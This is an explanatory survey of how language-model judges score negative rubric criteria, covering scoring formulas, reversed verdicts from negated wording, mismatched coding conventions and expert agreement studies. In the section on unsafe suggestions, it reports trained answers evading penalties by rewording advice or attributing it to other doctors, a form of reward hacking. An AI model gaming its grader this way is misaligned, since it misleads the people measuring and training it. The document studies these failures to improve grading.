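# How reliably language-model judges apply negative rubric criteria

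## What a negative criterion is and what counts as an error on one

Rubric grading scores free-form answers from AI models, such as medical advice or a legal memo, that have no answer key. A grader checks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Most criteria describe something a good answer contains. Others describe a fault, such as an unsafe suggestion or an irrelevant tangent, and carry a negative weight, so an answer with the fault loses points.

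Experts write many rubrics but rarely do the grading, because there is too much of it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 chat models on legal and financial questions with 19,356 criteria in total. A language model graded the responses, which took nearly 390,000 verdicts for a single pass. Researchers call a model in this role a judge (some papers say grader, verifier or autograder). Developers also train models using judges' rubric scores as the reward, so a judge that misreads negative criteria can distort a leaderboard and, in training, reinforce the wrong behavior.

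### A rubric with three items

Suppose an adult has had a runny nose, a cough and a mild fever for two days, and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot answers: "This sounds like a common cold. Colds come from viruses, so antibiotics won't help. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and see a doctor if you become short of breath or the fever lasts beyond the weekend." The rubric for this (invented) case has three items:

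- **+5:** Says which symptoms should send the user to a doctor.
- **+3:** Asks whether the user has any long-term illness.
- **−4:** Recommends antibiotics.

The first two are required items, which earn points when the answer contains or does something wanted. The third is a penalty item, which describes a fault and subtracts points when the answer has that fault. Other names for it in papers are "negative criterion" and "pitfall."

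The size of a weight shows how much the item matters. Akyürek and colleagues had their experts choose a severity level before choosing a number. Weights from −1 to −3 are for minor problems such as tangents, −4 to −7 for significant errors such as incorrect facts, and −8 to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. An item can penalize irrelevant content as well as false statements. One of their examples penalizes discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question.

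The grading prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the conversation, the answer and every rubric item in one message. For each item, the judge must return a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion. In *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, the judge checks each item separately. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), the training judges receive up to three items per call. A few set-ups use a graded scale instead of a yes or no. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), the judge gives each item an integer score, and an item weighted −10 with a score of 3 subtracts 30 units.

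The judge usually does none of the arithmetic. It returns verdicts, and a script turns them into a score. (There is an exception, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. That leaves no separate penalty verdict to check.)

For the cold answer, the correct verdicts are *met*, *not met* and *not met*. The last verdict is in the chatbot's favor, because "met" on a penalty item means that the answer has the fault. A judge can easily get this backwards.

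### From verdicts to a score

Mahmoud and colleagues define a normalized reward, in which required items count when the answer meets them and penalty items count when the answer avoids them. Write $w_k$ for the weight of item $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge says "met" and 0 if it says "not met". Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. In the example, that sum is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The answer earns 5 for the warning signs, nothing for the question it failed to ask, and 4 for not recommending antibiotics, so its reward is 9/12, or 0.75.

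HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses a different convention, which many later benchmarks copy. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the score for a case as the sum of points for all met criteria divided by the total positive points available, so committing a fault subtracts points but avoiding one adds none. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that the denominator leaves out negative weights because the best an answer can do on a penalty item is zero, so only required items determine the maximum. Under this convention, the cold answer scores 5/8, or 0.625. An answer that recommended antibiotics and did nothing else would score −4/8. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single cases and clips only a model's average to the range from 0 to 1.

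Within one rubric, the two formulas always rank answers in the same order, since each is a linear rescaling of the other. (Akyürek and colleagues' "min-normalized" score, which subtracts the worst possible total from both the numerator and the denominator, is algebraically the same as the normalized reward.) But the scores are not comparable across formulas. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on HealthBench both ways and got 0.212 under the original convention and 0.474 under the normalized one. Most of that gap is credit for faults that were absent from the model's answers. Under the normalized formula, even a blank answer to the cold question would score 4/12, because it recommends no antibiotics.

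Developers who train on such scores commonly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and reinforces those above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer.

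### Penalty items and absence-based items

The penalty item "Recommends antibiotics" (−4) and the absence-based item "Does not recommend antibiotics" (+4) describe the same fault. The absence-based item is worded as a prohibition and earns points when the fault is absent. The cold answer doesn't recommend antibiotics, so the correct verdict is "not met" for the penalty item and "met" for the absence-based one.

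The normalized reward is the same with either wording, because the answer collects 4 points out of 12 each way. But switching to the absence-based version raises the maximum HealthBench points from 8 to 12 and the same answer's HealthBench score from 0.625 to 0.75. Akyürek and colleagues give this as one argument for normalizing, since otherwise a benchmark could lower everyone's average just by rewording its items as negatives.

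Training sets tend to use the absence-based form. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) word their pitfall criteria so that satisfying them adds to the score, as in "The response avoids misinformation". A prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) tells a rubric-writing model to begin criteria that guard against failure with "The response does not ...". *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) combines the two forms. The judge sees a plain description of the pitfall, as it would for a penalty item, and answers PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT. The software records PRESENT as 0 and NOT_PRESENT as 1, so the item is scored as an absence-based one.

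The sign of a criterion's weight determines which form it takes, and the word "not" is an unreliable guide. For example, the sample medical rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' paper gives a weight of −1 to "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection" of a patient's blood acidity. This is a penalty item, and the fault it penalizes is an omission.

### The four possible errors

A judge can make two kinds of error on a required item and two on a penalty item. The table shows the normalized reward in the example before and after each error. The last row assumes an answer that is identical except that it recommends antibiotics.

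| Error | Judge's verdict | What the answer really does | Correct reward → reward given |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credit (false positive, required item) | +3 item "met" | Never asks about long-term illness | 0.75 → 1.00 |
| Missed content (false negative, required item) | +5 item "not met" | Lists the warning signs | 0.75 → 0.33 |
| False penalty (false positive, penalty item) | −4 item "met" | Advises against antibiotics | 0.75 → 0.42 |
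| Missed fault (false negative, penalty item) | −4 item "not met" | Recommends antibiotics | 0.42 → 0.75 |

A false positive is a "met" verdict that should have been "not met". It makes the judge too lenient on a required item, where it awards points the answer did not earn, and too harsh on a penalty item, where it removes points the answer should have kept. The false penalty in the table is easy to imagine, since the answer does mention antibiotics and a careless reader might stop there. On an absence-based item, a false positive means the judge overlooked a fault, so it is lenient, as on a required item.

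A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of items it covers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical rubrics. The rubrics contain required and absence-based items, all with positive weights, and no penalty items. For one candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrong "met" verdicts made up 37.1% of all verdicts and wrong "not met" verdicts made up 1.0%, which makes it an extremely lenient judge on these rubrics. If the same tendency to return "met" carried over to penalty items, it would be extremely harsh on those.

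Four other measures describe a judge's performance on penalty items. Suppose a judge checks 100 answers against the antibiotics item, and 10 of them actually recommend antibiotics. The judge penalizes 12 answers, 8 of them correctly.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real faults that the judge catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of fault-free answers that it leaves unpenalized, here 86 of 90, or about 96%.
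- **Precision** is the share of its penalties that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Medical papers call this positive predictive value.
- **Macro F1** folds both kinds of verdict into one number. The F1 score for "met" is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 0.73. The same calculation for "not met" gives 0.97, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.85.

### Why rubrics include penalties, and how few they include

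Without penalties, a dangerous answer can score full marks. In the example, an answer that lists the warning signs, asks about long-term illness and then recommends antibiotics gets 8 out of 12 with the −4 item, but would get 8 out of 8 without it. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, argues that scoring with only positive criteria rewards the correct parts of an answer without accounting for the harm done by the rest.

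Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same point statistically in *Eat Your Precision*. A reward for covering the rubric behaves like recall, the share of wanted content that is present, so it does not penalize redundant or false content unless a rubric item names that particular failure. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) give a severe example in *When Rubrics Fail*, where the same judge, using the same rubric, gave indistinguishable scores to two versions of a medical answer, one with a safe instruction and one with a hundredfold dosing error.

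A penalty item would have helped there only if its author had foreseen the overdose, and the need to foresee errors is the main difficulty with penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that it is far easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead, ramble or overstate. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are particularly bad at writing pitfall criteria, because this requires guessing which mistakes another model will make. *Beyond Fluency* avoids the guesswork by using separate negative criteria for each model, which record how that model failed on each prompt. This works for a fixed benchmark but is much harder in training, where the model's answers keep changing.

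Penalties and items that reward the absence of something make up a small part of most rubrics. The most cited figures come from Mahmoud and colleagues, who used a language model to sort 12,956 items from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check for each one. These items came from the RubricHub training collection, which contains rubrics that language models wrote for about 110,000 prompts (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *RubricHub*). Ryu and colleagues describe the collection as widely adopted. Items that reward the presence of something held 90.2% of the weight, items that guard against something held 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

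Negative criteria make up a similar share when items are counted rather than weighted. Pitfalls are 13.1% of the items in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data and 14.5% in their science data. In *An Inspectable LLM Council*, 415 of the 3,934 criteria (about 11%) have negative weights.

Neither of Mahmoud and colleagues' smaller figures is strictly a share of penalty items. Every weight in their RubricHub data is positive, so the 8.6% consists of prohibitions ("does not fabricate any eligibility criteria") and general demands for accuracy ("contains no medically incorrect statements"), all of which earn points when the answer complies. The 22.5% on HealthBench includes true penalty items, such as one for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. But their sorting is based on what an item checks and ignores the sign of its weight, so the share of HealthBench's weight that is negative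 could differ somewhat from 22.5%.

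## How wording and scoring direction can reverse a verdict

Some false penalties occur even when the judge understands the answer. For the item "Recommends antibiotics" (−4), a judge might explain that the chatbot's answer about the cold rightly advises against antibiotics, then return "met" because the answer handled that point well. The script deducts four points because it treats "met" as meaning that the fault is present.

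If the chatbot does recommend antibiotics, a judge that makes the same mistake and grades quality returns "not met", so the answer avoids the deduction. Suppose the judge reverses a share *r* of its verdicts on this item. An answer with the fault then loses 4(1 − *r*) points on average and an answer without it loses 4*r*, a difference of 4(1 − 2*r*). At *r* = 0.5 the item no longer separates faulty answers from the rest, and above 0.5 faulty answers lose fewer points on average.

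A more capable judge may still reverse the flag, because this error doesn't come from misreading the answer. But if the judge has to explain its verdict, a reversed flag is easier to catch than a misreading, because the explanation contradicts the flag.

### The warning in grader prompts

HealthBench-style grader prompts include a warning against this mistake. The version that Li and colleagues print for RubricHub states that some criteria describe something undesirable and carry negative points. Even for these criteria, the judge is told to set the flag according to whether the answer fits the description, regardless of the answer's quality.

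Two examples follow. In the first, a user asks whether smoking is good for them and the assistant says it is bad. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The answer was accurate, so the correct flag is false. In the second, the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, so the flag is again false. The prompt then gives the general rule: on criteria with negative points, a good response gets false and only a bad one gets true. (LexRubric's prompt has a longer instruction on the same point.)

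The smoking example is the harder of the two because its criterion, "fails to give accurate information", describes a fault by negating a virtue. The judge has to determine that the answer is accurate, apply the "fails to", and return false for an answer it has rated well. With "is overly verbose", the judge only has to check for the fault named.

Under another rule in the same prompt, the judge may return true for a criterion with several parts only if the answer meets all of them. This makes the judge strict on required items and lenient on penalties. For example, an answer that recommended antibiotics without naming a dose would receive no penalty under an item that read "Recommends antibiotics and gives a dose".

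The warning doesn't guarantee accurate penalties. Li and colleagues included it in their prompt, but they still attribute weaker training results to inaccurate verdicts on negative criteria, and they dropped such criteria from their rubrics. They don't say how many of these verdicts were wrong because the judge reversed the flag and how many because it misread the answer.

One template for penalty-only rubrics may make the criteria harder for a language-model judge to apply. It requires every description to begin "Penalize if ..." or "Apply penalty when ...". One sample item, with a weight of −8, penalizes an answer that ignores or contradicts an explicit constraint in the question. A human grader would know how to apply this item. But because it instructs the grader instead of describing the answer, it fits awkwardly into a prompt that asks whether the answer "meets" the criterion. An answer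 that obeys every constraint could seem to meet it, even though the correct flag is false.

### Double negatives in Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues' medical template for generating rubrics requires every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention ..." or "Recommends ..." and to have a weight of −1 or −2. "Recommends ..." works like the antibiotics item. "Does not mention ..." is trickier, because "met" means that the response left something out.

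Suppose the cold rubric had the item "Does not mention when to see a doctor" (−1). The chatbot's answer does mention it, so the correct verdict is "not met" and the answer loses nothing. A judge can wrongly return "met" because the answer is good, or because it ignores the negation and checks for the mention, as it does for the required items around this one. Either way, the good answer loses a point, and an answer that left the advice out would lose nothing.

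A script that applies the wrong sign can reverse a verdict even if the judge reads every item literally. Gunjal and colleagues print one sample rubric for medicine and one for science, and each contains a pitfall with a weight of −1. The medical pitfall, about rapid overcorrection of a patient's blood acidity, begins "Does not mention". The science pitfall says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds determines how well boric acid, which is covalent, dissolves. The two items have the same weight even though the medical one describes a fault and the science one prohibits a fault.

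For the training runs that add up separate verdicts, the paper replaces the generated weights with fixed values for each category. Pitfalls get +0.9, which suits the absence-based wording that the paper says they have. The table shows how each weight affects the two sample items if the judge reads their wording literally.

| Pitfall | What the answer does | Literal verdict | Effect with −1 | Effect with +0.9 |
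|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does not mention" the overcorrection risk | Mentions it | Not met | No deduction (right) | Earns nothing (wrong) |
| "Does not mention" the overcorrection risk | Omits it | Met | Loses 1 (right) | Earns 0.9 (wrong) |
| "Must not" make the ionic assumption | Avoids it | Met | Loses 1 (wrong) | Earns 0.9 (right) |
| "Must not" make the ionic assumption | Makes it | Not met | No deduction (wrong) | Earns nothing (right) |

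Neither weight scores both items correctly. The positive weight works for items like the science one, but it would reward an answer for the omission if a "Does not mention" item reached the judge unchanged.

In the medical sample, the fault also counts only if the answer recommends giving the full calculated dose of bicarbonate, 780 units, whereas the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. An answer that recommends 150 and doesn't mention overcorrection doesn't have the fault, although the words "does not mention the risks" are true of it. The judge has to handle a negation and a condition in one sentence, and return "not met" for an answer that did omit the risks.

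The wording problem remains when Gunjal and colleagues have the judge give one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of separate flags. The prompt says that an answer that "violates" several rubric items should score lower, and an answer that mentions the overcorrection risk literally violates "Does not mention the risks". However, a judge that sees the whole rubric may well infer what the item is for.

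### Four codes for an avoided fault

Other projects use different codes for the same outcome. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train a model to answer questions about images. They describe a pitfall as a condition that the answer should satisfy, so the judge's score is 1 when the answer avoids the mistake and 0 when it makes it. A reversed score is very costly in this system, because a confirmed pitfall violation cancels the credit for both the final answer and the required items. (A judge call that simply fails doesn't count as a violation.)

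Their rubric-writing prompt doesn't clearly specify that wording, though. It defines a pitfall as a common mistake or hallucination to avoid, with a weight of −1 or −2. A model could reasonably write an item such as "Claims that revenue fell". A judge that took this literally would give 0 to an answer that made no such claim, and the training code would treat the 0 as a violation.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, the judge answers PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, and code reverses the score for negative criteria. This keeps the judge's task simple, and the code will at least apply the reversal the same way every time.

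The rest of the method depends on that coding being right. It borrows a statistical model from exam design, which estimates an answer's overall quality from its pattern of passes and fails. Each criterion has a "discrimination", which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. If strong students tend to fail an exam question, its discrimination comes out negative, and exam designers suspect a mistake in the answer key. The model used here allows only positive values, so it can't detect that a criterion is coded backwards. A pitfall with reversed coding would count against every answer that avoided it.

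*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of military planning, has the most confusing convention. It gives models a packet of documents about an invented crisis and asks for a planning brief. Experts wrote 1,257 rubric items for ten scenarios, of which 157 (about 12%) are negative, with weights of −5 or −9. One of the −9 items asks whether the brief treats a moderate-confidence intelligence assessment as confirmed fact, and a brief that makes this error "passes" the item.

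The judge sees the whole rubric at once and lists only the items the brief fails. A negative item on that list is a mistake the brief avoided. The scoring script counts every unlisted item as passed, which for a negative item means the brief made the mistake. An item the judge wrongly omits therefore gives the brief false credit if the item is required and a false penalty if it is negative.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recognize that a truncated reply would have this effect, so they reject and retry malformed replies. Every reply they accepted lists at least 13 items. That protects against a reply that breaks off early, but not against a judge that overlooks one item in a rubric of 74 to 170 items.

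Their prompt has no warning like HealthBench's. Its general rule is to list an item if the brief doesn't clearly do what the question asks, which gives the right result on negative items when the judge follows it literally. But the prompt also describes an item's severity label as showing how damaging a failure is, even though failure is the good outcome on a negative item.

The table compares the correct record for an answer that avoids a fault under each convention.

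| Source | Correct record for an avoided fault | What the score does |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' grader prompt | False | Deducts nothing |
| Tian and colleagues | 1 | Leaves the other credit intact |
| *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* | NOT_PRESENT, stored as 1 | Rises, because the verdict counts as evidence of quality |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Fail | Deducts nothing |

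Anyone who reuses verdicts or rubrics from another project needs to check which scoring convention that project uses. A script that treats every 1 or "pass" as a favorable result would score two of these four correctly.

### MA-Bench's expert study

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four planners with formal training in joint military operations planning grade a sample of the judge's work. Each planner gave 190 verdicts, on nineteen items in each of ten briefs, using the same information as the judge. The planners tied two to two on 26 items, leaving 164 with a majority verdict to compare with the judge's.

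The judge agreed with the majority on 78% of the 164. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.54. These figures pool required and negative items. The breakdown by severity is much less even:

| Kind of item | Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required, critically important | 51 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Required, important | 47 | 85% | 0.65 |
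| Required, slightly important | 24 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Negative, detrimental (−5) | 20 | 70% | 0.37 |
| Negative, critically detrimental (−9) | 22 | 64% | 0.21 |

Put together, that is about 82% agreement on required items and 67% on negative ones.

The paper also gives the share of items that each side failed, so the direction of the disagreements can be calculated. On the 42 negative verdicts, the planners found the fault 7 times and the judge found it 19 times, with 6 cases in common. Measured against the planners, the judge missed one fault and gave 13 false penalties. Its sensitivity was 6 of 7, its specificity was 22 of 35 (63%), and its precision was 6 of 19 (32%). A judge that never reported a fault would have agreed with the planners on 35 of the 42 verdicts, compared with 28 for this judge.

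These numbers aren't a reliable measure of the judge's true error rate, partly because seven faults is a tiny sample. The planners also had trouble with negative items. Based on the graders' notes, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to polarity, since both people and the judge had to remember that a pass meant the mistake was there. Thirteen of the rubrics' negative items were also worded the opposite way from the rest, and the team corrected them before grading the benchmark. (The 13 false penalties are a count of verdicts in the sample, not of these items.) Some of the apparent false penalties may therefore be accurate readings of a badly worded item, or mistakes by the planners.

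It is hard to tell how much the correction helped. Kappa was 0.51 on the 137 verdicts whose items the final revision did not change, but that figure again pools required and negative items. The judge reported a fault on 45% of negative verdicts in the expert sample and 27% in the benchmark itself, or about four per brief. The lower rate is encouraging, but the briefs and items differ, and the paper reports no new expert check of the corrected items. I am therefore wary of its finding that every model's briefs contain three to five wrong moves on average.

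The polarity problem also affects how the team chose its judge. Candidates had to reach an F1 of at least 0.80 on "fail" verdicts, and the selected judge scored 0.82. But a "fail" means the response omitted content if the item is required and avoided a mistake if the item is negative, so this score is weak evidence of whether the judge can detect faults.

### What happens when a rating scale runs backwards

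Rating scales provide more systematic evidence on scoring direction. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same criteria with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. A judge that follows the meaning of the scale should give an excellent answer a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it to the normal scale, where the two scores should match.

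Judges are also somewhat inconsistent when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal version twice. Their measure is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of answers that get the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that get the same score in the normal and reversed runs, after conversion. A positive Δ means that reversing the numbers caused more disagreement than simply asking again.

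They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Δ was positive in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs and exceeded 0.02, the margin they chose to allow for ordinary inconsistency, in 30. On a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4 had a similar match rate, 81.9%, but repeated its own scores only 86.2% of the time, which means the reversal accounted for much less of its disagreement. Larger models were not necessarily less affected, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger Δ than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

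Six of the seven judges were least affected when checking whether a summary was consistent with its source, and most affected when judging coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are more stable when they can check a criterion against something external, but safety criteria were a notable exception despite being fairly explicit. If the pattern extended to penalties, verdicts on "Recommends antibiotics" would be less likely to be reversed than verdicts on "Is overly verbose".

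It is unclear how much of this carries over to yes-or-no penalties. But both tasks require the judge to give a good answer the label that usually goes with a bad one, whether that is a 1 out of 5 or a "not met", so judges that make mistakes with a reversed scale probably make some with penalties too.

But the size of the effect doesn't transfer to yes-or-no verdicts. The study counts exact matches, so a shift from 5 to 4 counts as much as a shift from 5 to 1, and only the second resembles a reversed flag. A middling answer can get a 3 on both scales, while a yes-or-no verdict has no middle. The reversed rubric also defines each score, whereas a penalty item often leaves the judge to infer the direction from a single sentence. Kim and colleagues leave yes-or-no verdicts to further research.

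A direct test would start with answers in which experts had marked the faults. The judge would grade each answer for the same fault under several wordings: "Recommends antibiotics", "Does not recommend antibiotics", and perhaps "Fails to avoid recommending antibiotics". Repeating the first wording would show how often the judge contradicts itself when the wording stays the same. Once the verdicts on "Does not recommend antibiotics" are flipped to match the others, any disagreement above that rate would be due to wording. The experts' marks would show which wording gave the most accurate verdicts.

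Neither study does this. MA-Bench has thirteen items in both a reversed and a corrected wording, which is most of what such a test needs, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't compare the judge's accuracy on the two versions.

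## Which kinds of fault are hardest to detect

Some faults are hard to detect even when an item's wording and scoring direction are clear. Padding and irrelevance seem to be the hardest, because any sentence might be the fault and the judge has to decide how much is too much. Overstated claims are probably almost as hard, though the evidence is indirect. A fault the judge can quote, such as a recommendation of a named drug, should be about as easy to confirm as required content.

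### Finding a fault and clearing an answer

A judge can justify a "met" verdict by citing a single passage. For example, the chatbot's answer about the cold tells the user to see a doctor if they become short of breath, and the judge can point to that sentence when it awards the five points. A "not met" verdict depends on the whole answer, so to clear an answer of a fault, the judge has to read all of it and rule out everything that might be the fault.

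A judge also has to search the whole answer before denying credit for a missing required item, such as "Asks whether the user has any long-term illness." But a good answer meets most of its required items and has few of the listed faults, so judges do this full search more often for penalty items.

Clearing gets harder as more passages could be the fault. Suppose an answer has *n* innocent passages that a judge might mistake for the fault, and the judge objects to each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a false penalty is then

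$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 2%, that is 2% for one passage and 45% for thirty. Only one sentence in the cold answer could be mistaken for recommending antibiotics, whereas every sentence is a candidate for "Contains irrelevant content". (Real judges don't work through an answer passage by passage, and their errors aren't independent, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect.)

Some faults are no harder to check than required content. Whether the rubric penalizes "Recommends ibuprofen" or requires "Recommends paracetamol", the judge has to find the drug's name and read the sentence around it. The argument that faults are harder to check is stronger for faults that could be anywhere in the answer, and for faults that a judge can recognize only if it knows what is true.

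### Unsafe suggestions

A judge needs no medical reasoning to apply the item "Recommends antibiotics", because the rubric's author has already decided that antibiotics are wrong for a cold. With a general item such as "Gives unsafe advice", the judge has to make that decision itself.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, give an example of a fault that can take detailed medical knowledge to detect. An 82-year-old has an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and an answer suggests a reduced dose of the blood thinner apixaban. The standard rule allows the lower dose only if the patient meets at least two of the criteria for age, weight and kidney function. This patient meets the age criterion, but the question doesn't give weight or kidney results. The suggestion doesn't look dangerous, so the judge has to know the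 rule and notice what information is missing. The original rubric had no item for this error.

The judge also needs a threshold for what counts as suggesting something. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 92 questions about lung cancer, sets a low one. Its judges record a hit when an answer endorses an unsafe recommendation, implies it or fails to refute it. The last condition makes sense for the benchmark's adversarial questions, some of which say that the patient has already started a dangerous treatment. An answer that goes along with this is unsafe even if it never recommends the treatment. But an answer to an ordinary question may never mention the treatment, which on a literal reading is also a failure to refute it, so the judge has to tell whether the silence is dangerous or harmless.

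GAPS sorts faults into four tiers: irrelevance, errors that don't change the final recommendation, inferior treatment choices, and critical errors such as a contraindicated drug or a wrong dose. A single critical error reduces the answer's score to zero, so one mistaken verdict can greatly change the score. Three models vote on each item, and the results agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time (kappa 0.77). That figure pools required and penalty items, so it doesn't separately measure the accuracy of critical-error verdicts.

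### How answers escape a literal penalty

A high threshold has the opposite problem. Dai and colleagues found answers that avoided penalties by rewording a recommendation or attributing it to other clinicians. For example, a chatbot might say, "Many doctors would prescribe amoxicillin at this point." On a literal reading of the criterion "Recommends antibiotics", this sentence only reports what doctors do, but a patient would probably take it as advice. The GAPS definition would cover the sentence because it implies a recommendation.

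These escapes came up while Dai and colleagues were training a model on tasks and rubrics that another model had written. They collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost a comparison to an answer that scored at least 0.15 lower. The model making the comparison could not see the rubric. GPT-5.5 then sorted the cases by what had gone wrong:

- In 33%, the winning answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no item penalized. This is a gap in the rubric, and even a perfect judge would have missed the fault.
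- In 29%, an item's wording was loose enough that the result depended on how the judge read it. Escaped penalties belong here, along with required items that a passing mention could satisfy. The paper doesn't count the two separately.
- In 17%, the rubric's ranking was defensible after all.

Most of the rest involved items that were themselves wrong or that rewarded invented evidence.

A model repairing one of these rubrics is instructed to describe the mistake directly, as in "Recommends continuing metformin at an eGFR of 25" (metformin is a diabetes drug, and an eGFR of 25 means poor kidney function). It may not begin a penalty with "Fails to" or "Does not", because judges tend to mark such penalties as met when the answer is correct. The new item must also target the behavior, not the exploit's exact words, since it will be used on later answers.

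A new penalty stays in the rubric only if the judge finds the fault in the exploit and not in an honest answer to the same question. Another answer can still avoid the penalty by phrasing the exploit's advice differently. In one run, the team attacked 293 rubrics again after their first repair and found a new exploit in 247 of them. However, 1,175 of the 1,451 items that the run added were required items rather than penalties, and these usually demanded the correct statement in place of the wrong one.

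### Factual errors

An answer about the same 82-year-old might give one point for age on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke risk score, when the correct number is two because the patient is over 75. If a penalty item describes this mistake, the judge only has to find it in the text. If the item reads "Contains factual errors", the judge has to know how the score works and check every other claim as well.

The threshold is less subjective than for most faults, but some cases are still debatable, such as when an answer rounds a number, gives advice that was correct until recently, or arranges true statements so that they support a false conclusion.

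In *Autorubric*, a paper on a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 chatbot conversations, 28 of which contained factual failures. It caught 17 of the 28 failures (61% sensitivity) and wrongly objected to 2 of the 72 accurate answers (97% specificity), so it missed faults far more often than it raised false alarms. The criterion was general and awarded points for accuracy, so the same judge might do better with one that deducted points for a named error.

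A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. A second round of annotation on half of the set agreed only moderately with those labels on accuracy (kappa 0.62), so some of the 11 apparent misses may be labeling errors.

In 14% of Dai and colleagues' cases, the rubric itself contained an error, was out of date, or accepted only one of several defensible choices. One finance rubric used an old tax rate, and an answer lost points for using the current one. A more careful judge would not have helped unless it overruled the rubric.

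### Irrelevance and padding

If the chatbot added a paragraph about flu vaccination to its answer about the cold, some readers would call it a tangent and others a useful reminder. A judge has to know what the user needs and decide how much extra material is acceptable, which is a matter of taste.

Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate graders for their training experiments on judgments of necessity and correctness. They split medical answers into units of about one sentence. A unit was necessary if it contributed to something in the rubric, and factually correct only if it contained no errors. The candidates judged 40 answers, and the team compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5). The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The first column of figures covers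 ordinary rubric items, which in this collection are mostly required items.

| Grader | Rubric items | Correctness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.348 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.735 | 0.542 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.534 |

All five graders did worse on necessity than on rubric items. Four also did worse on necessity than on correctness, although gpt-oss-20b's scores on the two were nearly tied. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did worse on correctness. The averages are 0.66 for rubric items, 0.57 for correctness and 0.49 for necessity. This is decent evidence that necessity is the hardest of the three for smaller models to judge the way larger ones do. It can't show how often either group is right, because no human experts took part.

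Another of their tests suggests that some necessity verdicts were false alarms. They deleted the sentences that a grader had called unnecessary when asked directly, and the answers' rubric scores gradually fell. Some of those sentences must have contained content that the rubric wanted. (The team's own FORK reward determines necessity in a different way.)

Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge label 100 chatbot answers as too brief, too verbose or the right length. It caught 14 of the 20 brief answers but only 2 of the 14 verbose ones, and labeled 11 of the verbose ones the right length. It objected to just one of the 66 answers whose length was fine. The second round of annotation agreed with the original labels less on length (kappa 0.51) than on any other criterion, as one would expect if the threshold for a bad length is a matter of taste.

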